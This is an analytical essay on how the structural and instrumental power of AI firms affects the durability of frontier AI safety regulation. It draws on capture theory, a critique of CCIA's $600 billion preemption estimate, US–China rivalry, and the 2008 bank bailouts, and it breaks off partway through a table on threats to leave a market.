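# The structural power of AI firms and the durability of safety regulation

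## Business power, capture and durable rules: the basic ideas

The structural power of AI firms is the influence they have over governments because the economy and the state depend on their business: the data centres they build, the models they sell and the technical knowledge of their staff. Political scientists developed the idea to study banks and owners of capital in general, long before anyone applied it to AI. A safety regulation is durable if it stays in force, keeps its substance and continues to be enforced. Structural power matters to durability whenever a government tries to place a burden on a company it also needs.

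Public support for AI regulation does not reliably predict whether rules pass or last. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October 2026 said the government does too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026 much as the legislature had written it. But *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the industry influences its regulators, describes a long-delayed British AI bill and a European code of practice whose drafters weakened it stage by stage until its human rights protections were optional.

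Part of the explanation is salience, or how much an issue matters to ordinary voters compared with other issues. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's rule of thumb, quoted in *Business Politics is Usually About Attempts to Exert Influence Rather Than Power* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2024), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". People can favour a rule without caring enough to punish the politician who guts it. Majorities for stricter regulation are common. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cites a 2011 Harris poll in which 73% of Americans wanted stricter regulation of food safety and 69% wanted it for banks. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), 66% supported more regulation of AI and 12% supported less, but AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy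 as a priority.

How much AI mattered to voters by the US midterm elections of November 2026 is open to dispute. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim 2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's reading looks safer, because the exit poll prompted voters with the issue and combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose over electricity bills without having any view on how AI laboratories should test their models. Voters who want regulation also lack an obvious party to reward. In a September 2026 poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026), 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

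### The firms and the rules

Birhane and colleagues use "Big AI" for a group that includes newer model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek) and older technology companies that have reorganised themselves around AI (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia). This is a reasonable list of who has power, but it is broader than the set of companies that must obey safety rules. Nvidia's influence, for example, comes mainly from selling chips, while safety laws usually target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Statutes identify these developers by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

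A typical frontier safety rule requires the developer to publish a safety framework, where it states which catastrophic risks it tests for, what test results it would consider dangerous, and what it would do in response. The developer must also report serious incidents to a public body by a deadline, normally 15 days under SB 53, and must not retaliate against employees who warn the authorities. Some rules add outside audits or evaluations. SB 53 does not require a yearly outside audit, though SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have.

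Much of this is disclosure. The company writes the main document itself and can usually revise it, so protection can shrink without any change to the statute.

Several AI laws used as comparisons have purposes other than preventing catastrophic risk. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and much of the EU's AI Act is modeled on product safety law, with checks before a system goes on sale. Such laws impose costs on far more businesses than catastrophic risk rules do, including employers and banks that merely use AI. What happens to these laws is therefore indirect, and sometimes weak, evidence about rules on catastrophic risk.

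### Two dimensions of business power

*Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke's study of the 2008 bank rescues, provides the most useful framework for understanding business power. It distinguishes the source of a firm's power from how that power operates.

Structural power comes from a firm's place in the economy. Governments want the investment and growth that firms supply, so officials have reason to care how firms will react to a policy. Instrumental power comes from everything outside the firm's core business, such as lobbying, campaign donations and hiring former officials. Culpepper and Reinke compare business to a poker player whose structural power is the cards in her hand and whose instrumental power is everything else, such as her poker face or the other players' hope that she will one day offer them a job.

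Either kind of power can work automatically or intentionally. Automatic power needs no action by the firm, because officials anticipate its reaction and adjust. Intentional power has no effect until the firm uses it. Earlier writers mostly assumed that structural power was always automatic, and that it shaped the agenda while leaving the details of a law to lobbyists. Culpepper and Reinke add the deliberate use of structural power in bargaining, which depends on what game theorists call an outside option, meaning what the firm still gets if it refuses the government's terms. A firm can have a good outside option without leaving the country, as long as it earns enough elsewhere to withstand any penalty the regulator can impose.

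The table follows their layout, with an AI case added to each cell.

| | Intentional | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Lobbying and campaign money. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz put $25 million each into Leading the Future, a political spending network that wants one federal AI law in place of state laws, according to Gage. | Business-friendly officials and the revolving door. Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral. |
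| Structural | The outside option. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. | Disinvestment. German authorities discussed withdrawing laws in order to stay attractive to technology companies, as Birhane and colleagues report. |

Real cases fit the table only roughly. Altman said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and a threat to leave gives a company little power once officials realise it will not follow through. In the French case, the automatic part is the effect on ministers still in office, who can see that such jobs exist. Anything O did for Mistral after taking the job was ordinary lobbying. The German discussions count as automatic only if officials were guessing what companies wanted. If a company had already asked, the discussions belong in another cell.

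Automatic structural power is the hardest of the four to study. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, report that technology shares fell sharply after the midterms because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this sort of reaction, which requires no threat from any executive, an "automatic punishing recoil". But a fall in share prices gives firms power over policy only if it leads legislators to soften their bills, and researchers cannot see legislators' reasoning. Culpepper and Reinke concede that researchers can observe the consequences of automatic power but not its operation, whereas a bargaining position leaves a record in the negotiations. Claims that AI firms get their way without asking are therefore easy to make and hard to refute, and they deserve more suspicion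 than claims about a particular negotiation.

Some scholars doubt that the distinction between structural and instrumental power holds, since a firm that lobbies well can make itself look indispensable. Culpepper and Reinke answer that the two call for different remedies. Campaign finance law is the remedy if AI companies win through donations, but limits on donations will change little if they win because the state cannot do without them. Governments would then have to consider the size of the firms or agreements with other governments.

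Bell and Hindmoor raise a different objection, that much of what people call business power is persuasion. They borrow their test from the political theorist Keith Dowding. Suppose an official prefers a strict draft of a law and a company prefers a lenient one. The company can threaten a penalty if the official chooses the strict draft, or offer a reward for choosing the lenient one. Neither changes the official's opinion of the drafts themselves. The company persuades the official if it gives reasons, with no conditions attached, that lead the official to think less of the strict draft. Dowding counts this as honest persuasion only if the company believes its reasons and would not have used just any argument that worked.

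The distinction matters for AI because a company may be right when it complains that a required test does not measure what the drafters think it measures. But Bell and Hindmoor's evidence is weaker than their concept, because it comes from interviews with corporate lobbyists in Australia, who have good reason to describe their work as friendly persuasion. Bell and Hindmoor also acknowledge that an official may listen more closely to a company that could do damage, and that American lobbying looks more aggressive.

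### Capture and the burden of proof

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Most discussions start from the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He saw rules that truly hurt an industry as exceptions.

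On this account, an industry mostly wants the state to protect it from new rivals. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every newcomer to the business. Stigler also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because they cannot vote on each issue separately and must leave the details to representatives.

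Applied to AI, the thesis predicts that the largest developers will welcome expensive rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. People in the industry also make this argument. According to Gage, the Leading the Future network believes that regulation entrenches incumbents. The argument is strong against some proposals, such as a costly licence to train models, but much weaker against SB 53, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue and so exempt nearly every start-up.

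For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists, who mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some policy goals too heavily over others. Carpenter and Moss call capture "corrosive" when it weakens protections rather than keeping competitors out.

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily, and they set a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

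- say what the public interest required, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

An outcome that business likes does not by itself meet this standard. It could come from an official's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that serves the public and also happens to suit some firms. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter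 ever since as evidence of capture, but it contains only a prediction by a man with an interest in the outcome.

The standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, which is a serious drawback where the decisive conversations are private. By this standard, research on AI has so far established little about capture itself. Birhane and colleagues sorted the means of influence into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. This is good evidence that companies try many ways to gain influence, but they state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Wei and colleagues found that agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 of their 17 interviews, which is evidence of what informed people suspect.

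Even proven capture varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence has reduced the benefit of a rule but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. Weak capture is not in itself a case for deregulation, because repeal would leave the public worse off, but Stigler's followers tended to go straight from a finding of capture to that conclusion.

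### Four fates of a rule

A safety rule, once adopted or at least seriously proposed, can meet one of four fates.

- Survival in substance: the rule is in force, its main duties are intact and an authority enforces them.
- Capture: the rule stands, but the firms have bent it to serve their own interests.
- Delay or erosion: officials postpone the rule, narrow it, or stop enforcing it.
- Reversal: a legislature repeals the rule, a court strikes it down, or a higher level of government overrides it.

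Delay, erosion and capture can be hard to tell apart. Delay and erosion describe what happened to a rule, while capture also refers to who caused it, so a rule can erode without capture. For example, a regulator can stop enforcing a rule because a company pressured it or because its budget ran out. Legislators also sometimes remove a duty because it was badly drafted, and whether that counts as erosion depends on what the duty was protecting.

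Survival and capture are the easiest pair to confuse, because the rule stays on the books in both cases. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large American firms that had paid to meet the federal limits on cotton dust no longer pushed to change them, and concluded that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, because American lawmaking has many points where a change can be blocked, or because the public supports the rule. The large firms' silence is consistent with all of these explanations.

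Reversing regulation can benefit the public. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board as the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard of proof for capture, though they have doubts even about this case. The board controlled the entry of new airlines for about forty years, until Congress ended that control to let competitors in. If we judged regulation only by counting the rules still in force, those forty years would have looked like a success.

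## How dependence on private investment restrains governments

A government cannot order a company to invest the way it can order its own officials to act, so it has to leave the company some prospect of profit. Charles Lindblom based his account of business power on this difference in "The Market as Prison", which Ferguson and Rogers reprint in *The Political Economy*, their collection on American public policy.

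Suppose a legislature considers a rule that would make an industry less profitable. Some firms expect lower returns and postpone expanding. Jobs and tax revenue fall, and voters blame the politicians in office rather than the managers who made the decision. Officials who foresee this weaken the rule or drop it, perhaps before anyone from the industry has called them. Lindblom called the loss of investment an "automatic punishing recoil" and thought that merely suggesting a reform could set it off. In his own town, a chemical plant gave off a smelly gas that irritated people's eyes. Neither the town nor the state wanted to stop the emissions because they feared the plant would move to another state.

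In this account, companies can restrain governments without meaning to punish them. A manager who cancels an expansion because a new rule has made it a bad investment is just being prudent. But Lindblom did not think the fear of losing investment was always justified. Businesses often predict disaster from rules they know they can live with, and he thought Chrysler was almost certainly wrong to blame environmental regulation for most of its financial trouble. Companies have an interest in influencing what officials believe, since officials act on what they expect companies to do. Governments can also soften the effects of a rule with tax benefits or loan guarantees.

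The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion in 1977 from a Marxist starting point, in an essay that Jacobin has republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He asked why governments look after capitalists' interests when, in his view, most capitalists do not know what keeps capitalism going. His answer was business confidence, the sum of individual firms' judgements about taxes, stability and government interference. Politicians of every ideology need a working economy to raise revenue and stay popular, so they avoid damaging that confidence.

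Block described the extreme case of a left-wing government that wins an election and presses on with major reforms, as in Chile under Salvador Allende. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. Firms raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which give owners more reasons not to invest. Unemployment rises, and the government loses its majority or the army removes it. Each owner is protecting his or her own money, so Block called conspiracies against such governments "basically superfluous". He considered lobbying and donations "the icing on the cake", an addition to the influence owners already have through their investment decisions.

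However, the growth of governments in the twentieth century shows that business confidence is not a complete veto. Block explained this growth by arguing that the veto fails in major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. There is little investment left to lose in a depression, and in a major war the government controls the movement of capital and orders much of what factories produce.

Lindblom and Block were mainly concerned with reforms that frighten business in general. A safety rule for frontier developers directly affects only a handful of companies. It restrains a government in the same way only if those companies invest so much that the government would feel the loss, or if other investors take the rule as a sign of worse to come.

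### Settled policies and expected ones

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test a strong version of the theory, in which every government under capitalism must protect the essential claims of the owners of capital, whoever wins the election. The model has wage earners, owners who divide their profit between investment and consumption, and a government that taxes and redistributes.

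Wallerstein and Przeworski found that dependence on private investment does not restrain governments in a static setting, where policy is already in place and nobody expects it to change. With suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. The type of tax matters, and in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995) they point to taxes on uninvested profits.

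A simplified calculation shows why such a tax need not deter investment. Let *t* be the tax rate on profits that an owner takes out of the business, and *r* the yearly return on investment. An owner who invests one more dollar gives up 1 − *t* dollars of consumption today. A year later the owner takes out 1 + *r* dollars and keeps (1 + *r*)(1 − *t*) of them. This is 1 + *r* times what the owner gave up, whatever the tax rate. With a tax of 40% and a return of 10%, the owner gives up 60 cents and receives 66 cents, the same 10% gain as with no tax.

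The tax no longer cancels out if the owner expects it to rise. Say the rate is 20% now and will be 40% next year. Investing a dollar then costs 80 cents of consumption and brings back 66 cents, so the owner is better off taking the money out before the increase. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore think the state may depend on capital in one sense, because a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can still reduce it while investors are waiting for it. In their 1995 paper, they similarly conclude that the ability to move capital abroad further constrains governments only when investors expect taxes to rise.

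This result does not apply directly to AI safety, because testing and reporting raise a developer's costs and so reduce the return *r* itself unless the government compensates the developer. The point about timing applies better. While a bill is pending, investors do not know whether developers will face a mild reporting duty or need a licence to train models, so they have to allow for both. Pressure on officials should therefore be strongest before a law is settled and ease afterwards. Postponing a law may also be a poor way to reassure investors, because it prolongs the uncertainty.

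Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found that low business investment went together with lower corporate tax burdens in 16 affluent democracies between 1965 and 1984, especially in economic crises. But the response was fairly small, and Swank concluded that governments have choices. The theory also fits taxes more easily than safety rules, since a tax cut is an obvious way to encourage investment. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that earlier scholars had trouble reconciling the state's supposed dependence with how often business loses political battles.

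### Federalism and the choice of options

In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) treat structural power as variable. It depends on whether officials believe that investment will go elsewhere, so firms that cannot easily move their assets have less power. It also depends on whether a policy would reduce profits. Many policies hurt some firms and help others, in which case investors give officials no clear warning.

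Dependence on private investment restrains governments more under federalism, because capital moves more easily between states than between countries. Hacker and Pierson's main case is the American welfare state. Before the Great Depression, state leaders feared that social reforms would drive employers away, which limited the reforms they would consider even when employers were not fighting them. The Depression shifted these decisions to the federal government. Employers lost much of the power they had from being able to move to another state, and had to rely on direct lobbying in a hostile political climate. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. Employers later softened some of its effects, but its basic framework lasted.

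States have been much more active than Congress in regulating AI, although on this argument they should be timid about it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 AI laws enacted by state legislatures in 2025 by early July (*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, 2025). This is probably because companies cannot escape every kind of rule by moving. A developer can avoid one county's taxes or noise limits by building its data centre in another, but to avoid a law on models offered to a state's residents, it would have to stop serving the state, not just move its headquarters. Hacker and Pierson's mechanism should therefore affect rules about data centres more than rules about models.

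Some writers think that structural power shapes the agenda, while lobbyists influence the details. Officials can see from a fall in investment that something is wrong, but not which clause to rewrite. Influence over the agenda is easy to miss. If every strong bill has already disappeared from consideration and legislators choose the stricter of two mild ones, anyone who studied only the final vote would record a defeat for business.

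California's SB 1047 may be an example. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes a letter in which eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Newsom that they feared for "the innovation economy of California". Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 did not restore its requirement for a yearly outside audit. We would expect this if worry about growth had ruled that requirement out. But much of the industry was also lobbying hard against SB 1047. The members of Congress may have been anticipating lost investment, repeating what companies had told them, or both, and we cannot tell which from the letter.

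### What AI investment is worth to governments

Investment by AI firms is now large enough to matter to a national government. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors that it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The three plans total about $500 billion, or roughly 1.7% of American GDP, although Amazon's figure includes warehouses and some of the money goes abroad.

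The effect on growth depends on how much spending rises rather than on its level. The three companies spent a little under $300 billion in 2025, so their plans implied an increase of about $200 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. This increase must add less than that to growth directly because national accounts subtract imported chips and servers. Even so, the long-run official forecast that CCIA uses is for growth of about 1.8% a year, and a government expecting that rate would notice if this spending stopped.

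A safety rule would have to be very burdensome to stop firms from investing in data centres. Writing a safety framework and reporting incidents cost almost nothing compared with the budgets for these projects, and the decision to build depends far more on electricity, chips and expected demand. A rule that held back new models for months would threaten investment more, because it would delay the revenue meant to pay for the data centres. Officials who treat both kinds of rule as equally dangerous to growth overestimate how much their governments' dependence on private investment restrains them.

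Data centres bring local governments a lot of tax revenue but few permanent jobs. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the state legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical centre needs up to about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data-centre markets, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from under 1% to 31%. A county at the top of that range has good reason to avoid upsetting the industry. But the county also has some power once a data centre is built, because the company can no longer move it to one of the many other counties it could have chosen.

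Local opposition limits this dependence. Residents who blame a data centre for noise or higher electricity bills may punish officials for attracting it, whereas Lindblom assumed that voters punish officials who lose investment. Hashim judged that AI decided few votes in the midterms, with local contests the exception. Technology shares fell afterwards, which suggests that investors thought some politicians were willing to give up the investment.

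Local opposition to data centres does little directly for AI safety. If one county rejects a data centre, the company may build it in the next, and people who object to the building do not necessarily care how its owner tests models. Opposition could even weaken safety rules if companies gave up on unwilling counties and became more valuable to those that still wanted them.

### The $600 billion estimate

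Officials seldom know how much a rule would reduce growth, so they are open to estimates from others. In November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

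| Part of the estimate | How CCIA calculates it | Amount | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tax revenue | AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and the government collects 17.3% of the extra GDP each year | $561 billion | None of this growth happens without preemption |
| Cheaper federal contracts | $1.3 trillion of professional services × 15% higher productivity from AI × 20% more use of AI | $39 billion | Preemption causes the extra use, and contractors pass on all the savings |

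Almost all of the result comes from the assumption about tax revenue. The 1.5% is the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of AI's effect on the economy, not of preemption's effect. CCIA treats the Congressional Budget Office's baseline as GDP without preemption, and that baseline plus all of the growth from AI as GDP with preemption. By 2035 the difference between the two is $659 billion a year, of which the government would collect $114 billion.

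This would be right only if state laws wiped out all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI. Wagener argues only that without preemption, adoption would slow and most of the benefits would arrive after 2035. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the growth, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. That figure is only an illustration, but so is CCIA's, because its analysis does not measure how much state laws slow adoption. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, when states had already passed well over 100 AI laws, and CCIA gives no reason to think the forecast assumed those laws would disappear.

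The figure for contracts has a similar but smaller problem. The 3% gain, calculated by multiplying 15% by 20%, is correct only if another 20% of all the contractors' workers start using AI. If 40% already used it and the number of users grew by 20%, the new users would be 8% of the workforce, the gain would be 1.2%, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. That version used a forecast from Goldman Sachs rather than Penn Wharton and a productivity gain of 25% rather than 15%. The total more than doubled between May and November, even though the saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion. Both versions attribute all of the AI growth in their forecasts to preemption.

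CCIA's underlying argument is reasonable, since companies do have to pay lawyers and engineers to follow different rules in different states, and a small company may stay out of a state altogether. A useful estimate would compare the use of AI in states with strict and lenient laws, or work out the cost of complying with particular statutes. It would also separate laws on frontier developers from laws on businesses that merely use AI, and include the value of the harm the laws prevent. CCIA's calculation leaves out that value, so its result would be the same however well the laws worked.

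The estimate also shows that dependence on investment restrains governments less automatically in practice than in theory. CCIA presented a vague worry about growth as a sum of money that legislators could imagine spending, and suggested a $2,500 cheque for every adult citizen as one possible use, but legislators did not have to believe the estimate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings rest on the group's own assumptions, and reports that House lawmakers were by then rewriting the leading preemption bill to let stricter state laws stand.

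### Rivalry with China

National governments depend on AI companies for military and technological strength as well as for growth, so officials fear that a rule will let China take the lead. Moving a decision from a state to the national government weakens the fear of losing a factory to a neighbouring state, but it does not weaken this one. The fear of falling behind China is also harder to check than a fear of job losses, because unemployment shows up in statistics within months, while nobody can observe how a race would have gone under different rules.

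Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to win the AI race. Companies have encouraged the idea. In its March 2025 submission on the US government's AI plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Companies can also use the argument against almost any rule. The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that Google was preparing to argue in its antitrust case that a breakup would harm national security.

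Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the policy makes sense only if removing rules speeds up innovation, the extra speed makes the country safer, and a technological lead lasts.

Abiri argues that a lead would not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is decent evidence that advantages spread quickly, but test scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a small gap in scores can hide a larger one in ability. A supporter of the race could add that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems greatly accelerate AI research. Abiri answers that such a race would push countries to deploy systems they cannot control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether powerful AI is more dangerous when a rival has it or when nobody controls it.

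His argument that rules do not slow innovation is less convincing. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. But carmakers usually had years to redesign their engines, while a test that an AI developer must complete before releasing a model directly delays the release, even if clear rules also reduce the company's legal uncertainty somewhat.

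On security, Abiri argues that deregulation would give adversaries better tools for disinformation and make biological weapons easier to build. This is hard to reconcile with his first point, that capabilities spread to China within months whatever the United States does. If so, American rules can delay dangerous uses of AI only briefly. The rules would still help against criminals and terrorists, who cannot train frontier models themselves, and help prevent accidents at American companies.

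The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on how much delay a rule would cause. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would not noticeably reduce a country's lead, while banning the training of larger models might eliminate it. Legislators do not always accept the argument. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from its budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

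A dispute in February 2026 partly tested this dependence. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The dispute went to court in March.

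If the department had depended heavily on Anthropic, it would probably have accepted the restrictions. It did need time, since the president's order allowed six months to phase the models out. But it had other suppliers and was willing to accept the disruption of switching. The government's threat to direct production also recalls Block's point about war. Once AI counts as a strategic asset, officials have a reason to protect the companies and a justification for commanding them.

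The dispute is weaker evidence about safety regulation, because the company wanted to keep restrictions that the government wanted to remove. The department was also disciplining only one company, so it could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. A safety law applies to every frontier developer at once, so if they all slowed down or resisted together, the government would have no other American supplier.

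## When a threat to leave is believable

Anthropic could afford to turn down the Defense Department's terms because it earned most of its revenue from other customers, which gave it an outside option. Culpepper and Reinke used the bank rescues of 2008 to test whether outside options decide who wins when a government and a large company disagree.

### Why HSBC could refuse and Wells Fargo could not

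After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the American and British governments both offered their banks public money in exchange for shares. Both wanted every large bank to take part, even those that did not need the money. If only weak banks took it, accepting it would mark a bank as weak, and taxpayers would own shares in only the worst banks. Healthy banks liked government guarantees for their borrowing but did not want the state as a shareholder.

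Banks close to failure had to accept whatever the government offered, so Culpepper and Reinke focused on three healthy ones, HSBC in Britain and JP Morgan and Wells Fargo in the United States. All three came through the crisis in similar shape. HSBC's market value fell 14%, JP Morgan's 13% and Wells Fargo's 7%, while large banks in both countries typically lost nearly half.

The American banks should have got better terms than HSBC if lobbying and political money decided the outcome. They had given politicians more money, their executives spoke to the Treasury far more often, and the Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, used to run Goldman Sachs. But HSBC should have done better if the outcome depended on how easily a bank could do business elsewhere. It earned only about 20% of its profits in Britain, whereas JP Morgan earned about 75% of its revenue in the United States and about 95% of Wells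 Fargo's loans were to American borrowers.

On 13 October 2008, US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks and pressed them to accept government capital. His talking points warned anyone reluctant that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said they would call the next day to tell the bank that it was short of capital and could not raise more privately. Wells Fargo and JP Morgan both took the money.

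British officials could not make such a threat. HSBC sent the head of its British business, rather than its chief executive, to meet the Chancellor, and said it would sue if the government tried to force it. American banks could also have sued, but Culpepper and Reinke argue that a bank would do so only if it could tolerate a hostile regulator.

They then added France and Germany.

| Country | Healthy bank and its dependence on the home market | Response | Result for taxpayers |
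|---|---|---|---|
| United States | JP Morgan (75% of revenue), Wells Fargo (95% of loans) | Accepted | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | Crédit Mutuel (94% of income) | Accepted | Gain of $1 billion |
| United Kingdom | HSBC (about 20% of profits) | Refused | Loss of $14 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank (27% of income) | Refused | Loss of $55 billion |

These cases count against several other explanations. France and Britain both had concentrated banking industries but got opposite results, so the ability of a few dominant banks to resist together doesn't explain the difference. Britain spent more on its rescue, relative to its economy, than France or Germany did, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Price doesn't explain HSBC's refusal either. Britain asked for a 12% dividend and the United States for 5%, but the United States also took warrants, which let it buy shares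 later at the crisis price, so the total cost to a healthy bank was similar.

Barclays, an apparent exception, avoided state capital despite depending heavily on the British market. But it kept the government's offer open until it had found investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and Culpepper and Reinke think it would have had to accept the offer if HSBC had not refused first.

The study is convincing about which banks could refuse, but less convincing about how much the refusals cost. Warrants in JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, which had not needed rescuing, brought the American government $3 billion to $4 billion. The gap between the American gain and the British loss is at least $22 billion, so most of it must have other causes, such as the condition of the banks that Britain rescued. The study also doesn't show how much foreign income a company needs before it can defy its government.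 BNP Paribas earned only 47% of its income in France, yet Culpepper and Reinke count it among the banks with little structural power.

### Gaining by doing nothing

*Politics in the Interest of Capital* (Woll, 2016) explains the bank rescues by how well the banks organised themselves. Governments wanted this because an organised industry could share the cost. The large French banks talked every day and set up a joint lending fund with public backing. Danish banks paid into a common fund that helped to wind up nine failed banks. German banks belonged to three groups with little solidarity between them, and Irish banks never approached their government as an industry.

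By 2011 France had gained €2.4 billion and Denmark €0.7 billion, while Germany had lost €16.6 billion and Ireland €35.7 billion, or 22% of its GDP. These sums were still provisional, and Culpepper and Reinke's figure for Germany is more than double Woll's.

Woll compares the negotiations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A government cannot let its banking system collapse, so if the banks do nothing, the government has to swerve. The banks do not need to threaten anyone or even agree on a plan.

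The two explanations overlap in Germany, where Deutsche Bank's refusal broke up the joint effort. Woll's account also covers Denmark and Ireland, which Culpepper and Reinke did not study. She reports that the healthier French banks refused a second round of state capital in 2009. Revenue shares cannot explain this refusal, because the banks presumably depended on the French market as much as before. The worst of the panic had passed, so the government probably had less to threaten them with.

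AI companies could gain by collectively doing nothing when a government needs their voluntary help, for example to pay for a shared testing centre or to contain a dangerous system that has spread across several companies' servers. They would gain little by doing this when the law requires them to publish a safety framework, because a company that does nothing is then breaking the law, and the regulator doesn't need to fine it quickly.

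### A test for threats to leave

An AI company that dislikes a rule can threaten to withdraw its product, move its headquarters, or put its next office or data centre elsewhere. People call all of these "leaving", but they cost the company very different amounts.

Suppose a company expects a yearly profit of *P* from a market before compliance costs of *C* a year. It keeps *P* − *C* if it stays and complies, and gets nothing from that market if it withdraws, so withdrawal pays only when *C* is greater than *P*.

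If a law applies to every company that sells in a market, a company that moves its headquarters but keeps selling there still pays *C*, plus the cost of the move. Moving helps only against rules that depend on where a company is based, such as some taxes. Building a data centre elsewhere does not avoid *C* either, but it may cost very little if another site is nearly as good.

These figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The company earns 500 in the market and would pay 60 to comply with the rule. Moving its headquarters would cost 25, and using the second-best site for a data centre would cost 5. If the company stayed and ignored the rule, it would expect to pay 200 in penalties.

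| Choice | Calculation | Profit left |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 500 − 60 | 440 |
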